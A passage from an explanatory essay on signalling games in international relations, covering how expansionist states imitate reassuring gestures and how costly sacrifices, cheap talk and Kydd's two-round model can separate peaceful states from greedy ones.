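# Copying of reassuring gestures by expansionist agents, and the sacrifice that tells the peaceful apart

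## Why a reassuring gesture invites imitation

In international relations, reassurance is the attempt by one state to convince another that it does not intend to attack or coerce it. A government that fears its neighbour buys weapons and looks for allies. The neighbour becomes afraid and does the same, and two states that wanted only to be safe can end up in an arms race or a war. Promises rarely stop this, because any government can make them. States therefore turn to reassuring gestures, which are actions, such as withdrawing troops from a border, meant to show that they seek only their own security. But a state that wants to expand can make many of these gestures too.

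Two rivals, A and B, each have 200,000 soldiers along a shared border. A announces that it will send 10,000 of them home. If A wants only to be safe, the offer makes sense because B may relax and cut its own forces in turn. The offer also makes sense if A wants a province on B's side of the border. A keeps 190,000 soldiers in place and can attack almost as well as before, and if B thins out its garrison and lets an alliance lapse, the province becomes easier to take. A would make the announcement in either case, so B learns very little from it about A's aims. When an expansionist copies a peaceful state's gesture so that others will take it for peaceful, this is called mimicry.

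Yoder argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that the temptation to imitate reassuring gestures is especially strong for a state whose power is growing. A rising state that grabs territory while still weak provokes opposition that could halt its rise, but if it behaves well now, it can expand later on better terms. Yoder also notes that in formal models, the most ambitious states consistently skip the pretence and pursue their aims at once, even when this provokes open opposition.

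### Two types of state

In the models, each state chooses between cooperating (cutting forces, keeping to a treaty) and defecting (arming, cheating, attacking). There are two types of state, which differ in how they rank the four possible outcomes. A security-seeker ranks mutual cooperation first, exploiting a cooperative partner second, mutual defection third, and being exploited last. A greedy state would rather exploit a cooperative partner than cooperate with it, but its ranking is otherwise the same, so it fears attack just as a security-seeker does. Other writers call the two types benign and hostile, or trustworthy and untrustworthy.

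Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, attach numbers to these rankings. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

Two security-seekers (a stag hunt):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Two greedy types (a prisoner's dilemma):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
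| A defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A security-seeker (A) facing a greedy type (B):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau. If the hunters all hold their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others go hungry. A hunter deserts only out of fear that someone else will desert first. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other side does (2 rather than 1 if it cooperates, 0 rather than −1 if it defects), so two greedy types who play once will both defect. In the mixed table, B defects because it is greedy, and A, if it knows this, also defects to avoid the −1.

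### Trust and the trust threshold

A security-seeker does not know whether it is playing the stag hunt or the mixed game. In these models, its trust, *t*, is the probability it assigns to its counterpart also being a security-seeker. Suppose for now that a security-seeking counterpart would cooperate and a greedy one would defect. Cooperating then earns A an average of 2*t* − (1 − *t*), and defecting earns it *t*, so cooperating is the better choice once *t* reaches one half. This is the trust threshold, the lowest level of trust at which a security-seeker will cooperate.

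The threshold depends on how the loss from cooperating with a defector compares with the gain from cooperating with a cooperator. In the tables both equal 1. If a state would lose 3 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector, the threshold rises to three quarters. Robert Jervis, the political scientist whose work set the terms of this debate, thought fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind needless rivalry. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself and still stop it. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not safely wait, so it had to react to every disturbance.

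Passing the threshold is not quite enough, because a security-seeking counterpart will cooperate only if its own trust is high enough. The threshold was calculated as if such a counterpart would always cooperate. Jervis illustrates the problem with the hunters. If one hunter voices a suspicion about the group, he gives the others a reason to desert, which gives him more reason to desert too. Two security-seekers can therefore defect against each other even when only one of them is suspicious.

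### Complete, partial and absent copying

A reassuring gesture is meant to raise the counterpart's trust above the threshold. Whether it can do so depends on how often greedy types copy it. Game theorists describe the possibilities as equilibria, stable outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) defines a pooling equilibrium as one in which every type sends the same signal, and a separating equilibrium as one in which each type sends a different signal. Semi-separating equilibria lie between these, with some types choosing at random between a signal that reveals their type and one that other types also send.

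Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the gesture's effect on trust. If all security-seekers make the gesture and greedy types copy it with probability *q*, trust after the gesture is *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*). Suppose B's initial trust is one third, below the threshold of one half.

If greedy types never copy the gesture (*q* = 0), trust jumps to 1 and B can safely cooperate. If they always copy it (*q* = 1), trust stays at one third and B keeps defecting. Copying then gains the greedy type nothing, so it will stop if the gesture requires any sacrifice. Complete copying therefore lasts only where trust was already above the threshold, and there the greedy type copies to avoid revealing itself. Pooling can also occur when the gesture is so dangerous that neither type makes it, and B again learns nothing.

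Partial copying settles at a rate that leaves B just willing to cooperate. If trust starts at one third, a greedy type that copies the gesture half the time brings B's trust to exactly one half, which is B's threshold. If the greedy type copied more often, B would stop responding, and if it copied less often, B would always respond and the greedy type would want to copy every time. At the threshold, B cooperates only some of the time, just often enough to make the imitation worth the sacrifice. Security-seekers therefore sometimes win cooperation with an honest gesture, and greedy types sometimes use a false one to exploit B.

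To reduce copying, the gesture must make the greedy type lose more than it gains from being trusted, which is what it gains when its counterpart lowers its guard. In the tables this gain is 2, because a greedy A earns 0 against a B that defects and 2 against a B that cooperates. A security-seeking A also gains 2, by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Since both types gain equally from being trusted in this example, only a difference in what they lose by making the gesture can tell them apart.

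A credible signal, Yoder writes, must impose a loss on a hypothetical dishonest sender, but not necessarily on an honest one. The standard example is a promise with a heavy penalty for breaking it, which a state that means to keep its word never incurs. However, Yoder finds few signals in the literature on reassurance that involve no loss for the honest sender. Unilateral military cuts, the most familiar gesture, can leave a peaceful state more exposed to its rival and to third parties.

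### Where the question came from

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. One group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and each unit of schooling costs the first group 1 and the second group 1/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay out of school if 1 is more than 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive ones attend if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. If *y*\* is below that range, everyone enrols, and if it is above, nobody does. If schooling cost both groups the same, no schooling requirement could separate them.

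Even when signalling separates the two groups, it can leave the productive workers worse off. With equal numbers in each group, everyone would earn 1.5 without signalling, and Spence shows that the productive workers end up with less than that after paying for their schooling. The analogy with states is also imperfect. A student knows the cost of a degree in advance, but a state that withdraws troops takes a risk, because how much it loses depends on whether the rival turns out to be greedy.

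Spence took the distinction between signals, which a sender can manipulate, and indices, which it cannot, from an earlier book by Jervis on international relations. Jervis's 1978 article gave the best-known statement of the security dilemma, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large also threatened every state with a coast or colonies, whatever Britain intended.

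Jervis argued that where defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, peaceful states could recognise each other by buying only defensive weapons. But he also saw that aggressors want defences, to guard one frontier while they attack across another. "Criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests," he wrote, and Hitler built a line of forts just as France did. A greedy state would willingly build forts anyway, so a rival that sees them going up has little reason to relax.

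The word "greedy" comes from Charles Glaser, who chose it in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) because "expansionist" and "aggressive" blur two motives for taking territory, the wish for more and the fear of attack. The standard policy advice, as Glaser explains in *Fear Factor* (2024), is to deter a greedy state, but the answer to an insecure state is less simple because of the security dilemma.

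Glaser's 1997 article also complicates the division of states into types. A pure security-seeker that faces a greedy rival may want to expand to make itself safer, and its preferences then become those of the prisoner's dilemma. Some game theorists objected that a player's payoffs should not change with its opponent, and Glaser conceded that a proper treatment needs a game of several periods. The models mostly keep the types fixed, which makes them tractable but leaves out the possibility that a frightened state and a greedy one behave alike for reasons other than deceit.

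### The dispute over the middle range

Offensive realists, who hold that states compete for power because no authority stands above them, doubt that gestures can show which states are peaceful. Yoder and Haynes describe the objection as a "Goldilocks problem". When a state feels secure enough to make a concession, a greedy state can make the same one, so nobody should believe it. When a concession is large enough to deter imitators, it is too dangerous for a peaceful state to make. These are the two forms of pooling, and offensive realists claim that little or nothing lies between them.

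In a policy brief for *International Security*, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers avoid serious arms cuts because cuts may leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute, while states planning aggression try to appear peaceful to lull their rivals. Rosato adds that great powers have rarely shown meaningful restraint. That record fits the theory but does not prove that they had no safe and convincing cut available. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), Rosato goes further, concluding that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

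Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues more narrowly that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage. In Montgomery's account, a defensive advantage, which many had thought helpful, makes this harder because it leads every state to adopt defensive forces. A peaceful state must then make a large concession to stand out.

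The signalling optimists answer that a middle range exists because the two types face different choices. In the tables, both lose 1 by cooperating with a defector. Against a cooperator, the security-seeker gains 1 by cooperating, while the greedy type loses 1 in forgone plunder. So the security-seeker is always more willing to take the risk. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other when this difference in willingness holds. Kydd later modelled a small test of cooperation followed by a larger one, and concluded that security-seekers can find suitable gestures however mistrustful they are at the start. Glaser and Kydd were among the scholars who replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), an exchange over whether great powers can discern each other's intentions at all.

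One of Rosato's objections is that intentions change and new leaders come to power, so proof that a state is peaceful today shows nothing about its future leaders. Jervis made the same point in 1978. No sacrifice made today, however convincing, can fully overcome this objection. But it applies to every state, so it gives no reason to think that greedy states in particular will go undetected.

Yoder and Haynes think the optimists have won the argument about rational states: if a gesture exists that greedy states will not copy, a rational observer cannot ignore it and go on assuming the worst. They do not claim that real governments behave this way. A model can show that peaceful states are more likely than greedy ones to make a given gesture. It takes experiments and the historical record to find out whether the recipients believe the gesture, and whether peaceful leaders dare to make it in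 the first place.

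## How large a sacrifice must be before the greedy stop copying it

Whether peaceful states can set themselves apart from greedy ones depends on two quantities: the smallest sacrifice a greedy state would refuse to make to win trust, and the largest a peaceful state would accept. A model with one sender and one receiver is enough to calculate both.

### The separation window

The sender knows whether it is a security-seeker or a greedy type, but the receiver does not. The sender chooses a gesture of size *x*, such as the number of divisions it disbands. Each unit lowers a security-seeker's payoff by *k_s* and a greedy type's by *k_g*, whatever the receiver does next. The receiver then either trusts the sender and lowers its guard, or stays armed. Being trusted raises a security-seeker's payoff by *V_s* and a greedy type's by *V_g*. A sender that makes no gesture and is not trusted has a payoff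 of 0.

Suppose the receiver trusts a sender that makes a gesture of size *x* and distrusts one that does not. A greedy type that copies the gesture gets *V_g* − *k_g*·*x*, so it has no reason to copy once *x* reaches *V_g*/*k_g*. A security-seeker gets *V_s* − *k_s*·*x*, so it is willing to make the gesture as long as *x* is no more than *V_s*/*k_s*. Both conditions hold when

*V_g*/*k_g* ≤ *x* ≤ *V_s*/*k_s*.

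The separation window is the range of sacrifices that a security-seeker would make but a greedy type would not. Suppose trust is worth 3 to a security-seeker and 6 to a greedy type, which can exploit a partner that has lowered its defenses. Suppose also that giving up each unit is a loss of 1 to the security-seeker and 3 to the greedy type, perhaps because the greedy type would need those divisions for an attack. The window then runs from 2 to 3 units.

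| Size of gesture | Security-seeker's payoff if it wins trust | Greedy type's payoff if it wins trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −6 |

Both types would make a gesture of size 1, and neither would make one of size 4. At size 2, the greedy type just breaks even and, by assumption, does not make the gesture.

The window exists only if its lower edge is no higher than its upper edge, which means that *V_g*/*V_s* must be no more than *k_g*/*k_s*. In the example, the greedy type values trust twice as much as the security-seeker does, but its unit cost is three times as high, so the window exists. If the greedy type's unit cost falls to 1, it will copy any gesture smaller than 6, while the security-seeker still gives up at 3, so the window is empty. A unit cost higher than the security-seeker's may still be too low. At 1.5 it is 50%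 higher, but the greedy type copies any gesture smaller than 4, so the window is still empty.

Greedy and peaceful governments could realistically find each unit of sacrifice equally hard to bear, because many sacrifices consist of money or effort that any government would miss. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on countries that might gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, predicts that sacrifices with purely informational effects will not easily separate restrained actors from aggressive ones.

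Economists call the requirement behind the window the single-crossing condition. It compares how much the chance of winning trust must rise for each type to make up for one more unit of sacrifice. In the example, the chance must rise by 1/3 for the security-seeker, which loses 1 per unit and values the prize at 3, and by 1/2 for the greedy type, which loses 3 per unit and values the prize at 6. On a graph with the size of the gesture along the bottom and the chance of winning trust up the side, each type has lines joining the combinations it likes equally well. The security-seeker's lines are flatter, so a line of one type can cross a line of the other only once. Kreps and Sobel show that when single crossing holds, no equilibrium has the better type sending a smaller signal than the worse type.

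If the greedy type's unit cost is 1, its figure drops to 1/6 and the order reverses. Greedy types are then more willing than security-seekers to make large sacrifices to gain trust, so a receiver would have more reason to suspect a large concession than a modest one.

### Gestures too small to deter copying

Suppose now that the only available gesture has size 1, and the receiver starts with a trust of 0.2 and has a threshold of 0.5. The stable outcome is semi-separating, as in the earlier example of partial copying. Greedy types copy with probability *q*, and the receiver responds with probability *r*.

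Two indifference conditions fix these probabilities. The receiver will respond some of the time only if its trust after the gesture is exactly at the threshold:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*) = 0.5, so *q* = 1/4.

A greedy type will copy some of the time only if copying gains it nothing on average:

6*r* − 3 = 0, so *r* = 1/2.

A security-seeker always makes the gesture, because it earns 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 1/2 by making it and nothing otherwise. Of 100 senders, 20 are security-seekers that make the gesture and 20 are greedy types that copy it. The receiver trusts half of these 40, and half of those it trusts are greedy.

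The first equation does not include the size of the gesture, so raising the size from 1 to 1.5 leaves the rate of copying at a quarter. The receiver's response rises from one half to three quarters, because a greedy type needs better odds to justify a larger sacrifice. Copying stops only when the gesture reaches 2. An observer who saw greedy states copy a series of growing concessions at the same rate could easily conclude that size makes no difference, even if the next concession would be large enough to stop the copying.

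The rate of copying depends on how much the receiver trusts the sender at the start and how much trust it needs before it responds. If initial trust is 0.1 instead of 0.2, only one greedy type in nine copies the gesture. Greedy types copy less often when the receiver is more suspicious, because the receiver would stop responding to the gesture if they copied it more.

The security-seeker does best with a gesture of 2, the smallest one that greedy types will not copy. Its average payoff is half the size of the gesture up to that point, so a gesture of 1 earns it 0.5 and a gesture of 2 earns it 1. Beyond 2 its payoff falls, because it sacrifices more than it needs to convince the receiver.

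### Staying silent when trust is high

If trust starts at 0.6, the receiver lowers its guard without any gesture, so the security-seeker gets its full 3 and the greedy type its full 6. To separate itself from the greedy type, the security-seeker would have to sacrifice at least 2, leaving it with 1 and the greedy type with nothing. Only the receiver would benefit. If it gains 1 by trusting a security-seeker and loses 1 by trusting a greedy type, as in the earlier tables, separation would raise its average gain from 0.2, the result of trusting everyone, to 0.6.

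Separation can still be an equilibrium at this level of trust. If the receiver takes silence as proof of greed, a security-seeker earns 0 by staying silent and 1 by sacrificing 2, so it makes the sacrifice. There are also pooling equilibria in which every sender makes the same wasteful gesture, of any size up to 2, only because omitting it would look greedy.

### Which outcome to expect

A model with this many equilibria predicts little without a way of choosing among them. The usual tool is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps set out in 1987. It restricts what the receiver can believe when a sender does something that no type does in equilibrium. The receiver rules out any type that would do worse than in equilibrium by making that move, even if it brought the best possible response. If one of the remaining types would then be sure to gain from the move, the equilibrium fails the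 criterion.

In one separating equilibrium, security-seekers make a gesture of 2.5 and earn 0.5. If one of them makes a gesture of 2.1 instead, the receiver should infer that the sender is a security-seeker, because a greedy type would lose by making that gesture even if it won trust (6 − 6.3). The sender then earns 0.9, so the original equilibrium fails. The same reasoning eliminates every separating equilibrium except the one at 2, which economists call the least-cost separating outcome. When trust starts at 0.2, it also eliminates the outcome in which nobody makes a gesture and, if larger gestures are available, the semi-separating equilibrium at 1.

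When trust starts at 0.6, the criterion cannot eliminate the outcome in which everyone stays silent, because a silent security-seeker is already trusted and has nothing to gain by signalling. This result depends on the receiver having only two possible responses. In Spence's labour market, pay rises gradually with employers' beliefs, so a more productive worker who is pooled with less productive ones could always gain by standing out. The criterion therefore eliminates pooling in that market, however rare the less productive workers are.

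*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) uses Spence's example of two kinds of worker, who produce 1 and 2. Suppose one worker in ten is the less productive kind. If nobody goes to school, employers pay everyone 1.9. In the least-cost separating outcome, productive workers keep 1.5 after paying for a unit of schooling and the others get 1, so both groups are worse off than they would be without schooling. Yet the criterion eliminates the outcome without schooling. If a worker gets 0.15 units of schooling, employers reason that a less productive worker could get at most 1.85 by doing so, which is below 1.9, while a productive one could get 1.925. They conclude that the worker is productive, which gives productive workers a reason to get that schooling, and the outcome in which nobody does can't last.

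Even if only one used car in a hundred is a lemon, the owners of the other 99 must offer long warranties, but they offer none if there are no lemons. Kreps and Sobel call this abrupt change perhaps the least appealing feature of the theory.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that the reasoning stops too early. If productive workers leave the pool, employers will pay 1 to those who stay. The less productive workers will then also want the 0.15 units of schooling, since 1.85 is better than 1. Employers who foresee this will pay 1.9 to workers with a little schooling, the same as before, so the productive workers have no reason to leave. The criterion changes employers' beliefs about workers who leave without changing their beliefs about those who stay, and the two beliefs cannot both be right.

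Zeng proposes a different test, which compares whole equilibria and selects the one the sender would want the receiver to have in mind. In Spence's game, this is the equilibrium that is best for the most productive workers. They prefer pooling if the less productive group makes up at most half of the workforce, and separation otherwise. Applied to reassurance, the test selects silence when trust starts at 0.6, because the security-seeker then earns 3 rather than 1. When trust starts at 0.2, it selects the gesture of 2, because silence would earn the security-seeker nothing.

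With more than two types, the outcome can lie between full pooling and full separation. In one of Zeng's examples, 35 percent of workers produce 1, 20 percent produce 2 and 45 percent produce 3. Full pooling pays everyone 2.1. The best workers do slightly better (2.13) by getting 1.1 units of schooling, even though the middle group copies them. The middle group would prefer full pooling, but once the best workers get schooling, it would earn only 1.36 without it, so it copies them and gets 1.85. States also differ in how greedy they are, and a gesture might similarly deter the most ambitious from copying it while moderately greedy states still do.

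The intuitive criterion does not always favour separation. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a borrower that offers an interest rate to an investor and later either honours the debt or reneges. Borrowers differ in how large a debt they would honour, which the investor cannot observe. In this game the criterion eliminates separation and leaves only an outcome in which every borrower offers the same rate.

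When trust is below the threshold, a security-seeker has to do something to win cooperation, and both tests select the smallest sacrifice that the greedy would not copy, if one exists. The dispute matters most for reassurance when trust is already above the threshold. The case for expecting sacrifices is then weak, and a state's failure to make one is not a sign of greed.

### Reassurance after a scare

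The one-sender model takes the receiver's initial trust as given. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) instead derive suspicion from earlier encounters. Everyone lives for two periods, and in each period an old member of one group meets a young member of another. Each group is permanently either normal or bad. Members of a normal group prefer peace if the other side will keep it, and members of a bad group always fight.

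*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) uses the same types and payoffs. It distinguishes mistrust, or doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, an imperfect view of what the rival did. The model includes both. A young person observes the old opponent's action once, sometimes misreads it, and carries no other memory into old age.

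Mutual peace is worth 1 to a normal player, and mutual conflict is worth 0. A player who keeps the peace while the other fights loses *l*, and one who fights while the other keeps the peace gains *g*, which is less than 1. A normal player should therefore keep the peace if the other will do the same with probability at least *l*/(1 + *l* − *g*). When *l* and *g* are both 1/2, this is the earlier stag hunt with every payoff halved, and the cutoff is again one half.

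Before the two players act, the old player can send a private message by giving up some payoff, the same amount for normal and bad senders. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe an equilibrium in which normal senders with a benign memory stay silent and those with an alarming memory sometimes send the message. Bad senders copy the message just often enough to keep the receiver's trust at the cutoff.

Suppose that 60 percent of groups are bad, that half of normal senders have an alarming memory, and that 60 percent of those send the message. Three in ten normal senders then send it. If two in ten bad senders copy them, messages come equally often from normal and bad groups, so the receiver's trust after a message is one half. Suppose also that an alarmed sender thinks the other group has a 0.3 chance of being normal. If the message requires a sacrifice of 0.12, this sender is indifferent about sending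 it when normal receivers respond peacefully 60 percent of the time. No alarmed sender would sacrifice more than 0.3, the chance that the receiver is normal and can be persuaded.

When two normal groups meet after an alarm, they always end up in conflict without messages. In this example, messages let them keep the peace 36 percent of the time, so fewer conflicts begin. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that the conflicts that do begin last just as long, because a conflict ends only when a young person mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens one time in ten, the average conflict lasts ten periods with or without messages.

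The printed proofs do not establish all of these claims. The claim that only alarmed senders offer reassurance rests on an inequality that is backwards. A sender with a benign memory thinks the other group is more likely to be normal, so it gains more from a message that persuades only normal groups. If that sender puts the chance at 0.5, the message is worth 0.2, well above the sacrifice of 0.12 needed to send it. The proof also sets a rate at which bad senders copy the message but doesn't check that they would be willing to copy at that rate. They are willing in the example above, but would not be at most other levels of sacrifice.

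Another weakness of the result about duration is that it depends on small sacrifices (below 0.075 in the example), at which normal senders offer reassurance and then fight anyway. A receiver who understood this would fight too, and the message would achieve nothing. With larger sacrifices, an alarmed sender can send the same message mid-conflict and sometimes restore peace, so conflicts should become shorter as well as rarer. The model's account of how conflicts start is more secure. It shows that a private message can prevent some of them even though bad groups copy it.

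Gyarmathy and Lukyanov construct two equilibria for the case where the message and what followed it might leak to the public. Both can exist however small the chance of a leak. In one, the first leaked success leads all later normal players to keep the peace for good, while in the other, a leaked failure leads them to distrust each other for good. If people gradually forget the public record, the peace and the distrust each last a long time but not forever. Which equilibrium arises depends on how later generations interpret the record, which the model does not specify.

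Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges where institutions can rally people around a first success, and private channels elsewhere. They also predict longer conflicts after publicised failures. Their proof again uses the low-cost range, but historians could test the prediction.

### Talk that costs nothing

In the one-sender example, the receiver responds less as the gesture gets smaller, and not at all when its size is zero. Both types will say whatever wins trust, so their words carry no information. Game theorists call messages that require no sacrifice "cheap talk", and Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also find it useless in their model. But this conclusion depends on who speaks and what the parties are unsure about.

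In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) let both sides talk and replace the two types with a continuous range of costs. Each of two governments privately knows what it would cost to build a new weapon. A government suffers a large loss if its rival arms and it does not, and makes a small gain if it arms alone. A few governments have costs below that gain and will arm whatever their rival does.

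These committed aggressors can set off an arms race even when they are rare. Suppose governments' costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 1, being unarmed against an armed rival means a loss of 1.5, and arming against an unarmed rival is worth 0.05. The 5 percent of governments with costs below 0.05 are then certain to arm. Knowing this, governments with costs up to 0.12 arm in self-defence. With 12 percent arming, governments with costs up to 0.23 arm too. The threshold rises to 0.38, 0.60 and 0.92, and then everyone arms. Nearly all of these governments would have preferred that nobody did.

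Now let each government first announce that it is a hawk or a dove. The obvious arrangement, in which tough governments say hawk and peaceful ones say dove, does not work, because a declared hawk provokes its rival to arm and would do better to say dove. Baliga and Sjöström find a less obvious one that does. With the numbers above it divides governments into three groups:

| Group | Share | Announcement | Behaviour |
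|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs) | 12.5% | Dove | Always arms |
| Fairly tough | 25% | Hawk | Arms unless the rival also says hawk |
| Normal (highest costs) | 62.5% | Dove | Arms only if the rival says hawk |

Fairly tough governments say honestly that they are hawks because they care most about matching what the rival does. Saying so provokes more rivals, but it tells them exactly what to expect. Very tough governments pose as doves to catch normal rivals unarmed. Normal governments accept this danger because it is small enough and because the fairly tough have identified themselves. Fear would otherwise spread from the very tough to the normal governments through the fairly tough, but it does not reach the normal ones when the fairly tough no longer claim to be doves.

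In this example neither side arms in 45 percent of meetings, whereas without talk both sides always arm. If the gain from arming alone is so small that fewer than one government in 200 is a committed aggressor, the figure is about 77 percent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches 100 percent as committed aggressors become rarer. Talk helps by sorting out the governments in the middle. It exposes none of the committed aggressors, because they copy the doves completely.

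Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are much more pessimistic about diplomacy. In their model, two governments are unsure whether military technology favours attack, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would put them in a stag hunt. Each gets a slightly inaccurate reading of which it is. A government whose reading clearly favours attack will defect. One with a slightly better reading also defects, because it fears that its rival may have seen the worse one, and the same fear leads governments with still better readings to defect.

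In the main examples, if the trust threshold is above one half, each further round of reasoning about the other government's fears raises the reading a government needs before it will cooperate, until no reading is high enough. Both governments can be certain that they are in a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, and still defect.

Talk does not help the governments in the cases that Acharya and Ramsay examine. In one version of the game, no exchange of messages makes any difference. In two others, letting one government choose from any finite list of messages changes nothing. Letting both choose between two messages also changes nothing, provided that a government loses little by defecting against a cooperative partner. Acharya and Ramsay have no general proof that talk must fail, and they suspect that costly signals would often work.

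They trace the disagreement to the kind of doubt involved. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments differ in their own costs of arming, so some will accept a little less restraint from the rival to know what it will do. When governments differ instead in how they read a shared situation, their motives do not vary in this way, and every government wants to say whatever makes the other cooperate.

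The fear that a rival is secretly greedy is a doubt about the rival's own preferences, so it is closer to Baliga and Sjöström's case. Acharya and Ramsay think their own assumptions fit the lead-up to the First World War but not the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. But Baliga and Sjöström's optimistic conclusion holds only if both sides agree that committed aggressors are rare, which a frightened government may not believe.

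### When larger gestures stop working

A bigger sacrifice is not always better evidence of good intentions. In the one-sender model, each extra unit of sacrifice is the same loss to the sender as the last, so if single crossing holds for small gestures, it also holds for large ones. Chen, Ishida and Suen (2020), in *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, study what happens when single crossing holds for small signals but reverses for large ones.

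Their leading example is a worker who invests in a signal and later takes a test. Workers who pass are promoted whatever their reputation, while those who fail have to rely on their reputation. Able workers are more likely to pass, so they need a good reputation less. Suppose one worker is twice as able as another and has a 40 percent chance of passing, against the other's 20 percent. With suitable costs, the able worker needs a gain in reputation of 0.83 + 1.67*a* in return for slightly increasing a signal of size *a*, and the less able worker needs 1.25 + 1.25*a*. The able worker is therefore more willing than the other to add to a signal below 1, and less willing above 1.

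Chen and colleagues show that when ability varies continuously, the least able workers still separate, each sending a distinct signal. Above some level of ability, workers pool in pairs, and the signal first rises with ability and then falls. Some of the most able workers therefore send the same modest signal as workers of middling ability, which economists call countersignalling. A state with a long peaceful record may likewise have little to gain from a dramatic concession, while a state with a mixed record needs one more.

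The reversal can also close the separation window. Suppose that in the one-sender example the security-seeker still loses 1 from the first unit but loses 3 from each later unit, because the state is now giving up forces it needs for its own defence. The greedy type still loses 3 from every unit. The security-seeker will now concede no more than 1.67 units, while the greedy type copies any concession below 2. Nothing changes for concessions of up to 1 unit, so a government that judged only by small concessions would wrongly expect that a somewhat larger one could prove its good faith.

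## Kydd's two-round model and the stakes of the first step

In the one-sender model, the amount each type loses per unit of sacrifice was an assumption. Andrew Kydd offered a reason to expect greedy states to lose more, in a model published in 2000 and developed in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. The gesture is cooperation, first on a lesser matter and then on the main one. The two types lose different amounts because they rank the outcomes differently.

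### The game

Two players meet twice. Each knows its own type but not the other's, and they start with the same level of trust in each other, *t*. They choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, revise their trust and choose again. First-round payoffs equal second-round payoffs multiplied by α. If α is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second, and if α is 2, it matters twice as much. For the two rivals with 200,000 soldiers each, the first round might be a mutual withdrawal from one stretch of the border, and the second a treaty that halves both armies.

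Yoder and Haynes, who tested the model in a laboratory, used these second-round payoffs:

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security-seeker cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| Security-seeker defects | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Greedy type cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
| Greedy type defects | 1 | 1/3 |

These payoffs are the ones from the earlier tables, rescaled by adding 1 and dividing by 3, so a security-seeker still needs trust of at least one half to cooperate in the second round. A greedy type always defects in the second round because there is no later round in which it could benefit from having cooperated.

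### Four equilibria

How the two types behave in the first round depends on trust and on α.

| Equilibrium | Conditions | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative pooling | High trust, low stakes | Both types cooperate | Security-seekers cooperate, greedy types defect |
| Semi-separating | Low trust, low stakes | Security-seekers cooperate, greedy types sometimes copy them | After mutual cooperation, security-seekers sometimes cooperate, greedy types defect |
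| Separating | Low trust, middling stakes, or high trust, high stakes | Security-seekers cooperate, greedy types defect | Two security-seekers cooperate, all others defect |
| Competitive pooling | Low trust, high stakes | Both types defect | Both types defect |

In the cooperative pooling equilibrium, every greedy type copies the security-seekers by cooperating in the first round. Suppose trust is two thirds and the first round matters as much as the second (α = 1). By cooperating in the first round, a greedy type gives up 1/3. In return, it has a two-thirds chance of meeting a security-seeker that will cooperate again, and exploiting it brings 1 instead of 1/3. The expected gain is 4/9, which is more than 1/3, so the greedy type waits until the second round to defect. If α is 2, waiting means giving up 2/3, so the greedy type defects at once. At this level of trust, the first round exposes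 greedy types only if it is worth at least 4/3 as much as the second.

Copying is partial when both trust and stakes are low. With trust of one third and α of 0.6, there is an equilibrium in which greedy types copy two times in five. Mutual cooperation then raises trust to 5/9, and security-seekers cooperate in the second round nine times in ten. Trust has to rise above one half because the other side may be greedy, or may be a security-seeker that defects out of fear. Multiplying 5/9 by 9/10 gives an even chance of cooperation, which is just enough for a security-seeker to take the risk.

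There is also a fifth equilibrium, in which everyone defects in both rounds whatever the stakes and the level of trust. Kydd sets it aside because two sufficiently trusting security-seekers would be unlikely to settle for it when they could both do better. The model therefore describes what reassurance can achieve if the players expect it to work, but doesn't explain how they come to expect that.

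### The edges of the separation window

To find when separation is possible, suppose that security-seekers cooperate in the first round and greedy types defect. Each type then compares what it loses in the first round by cooperating with what that cooperation gains it in the second.

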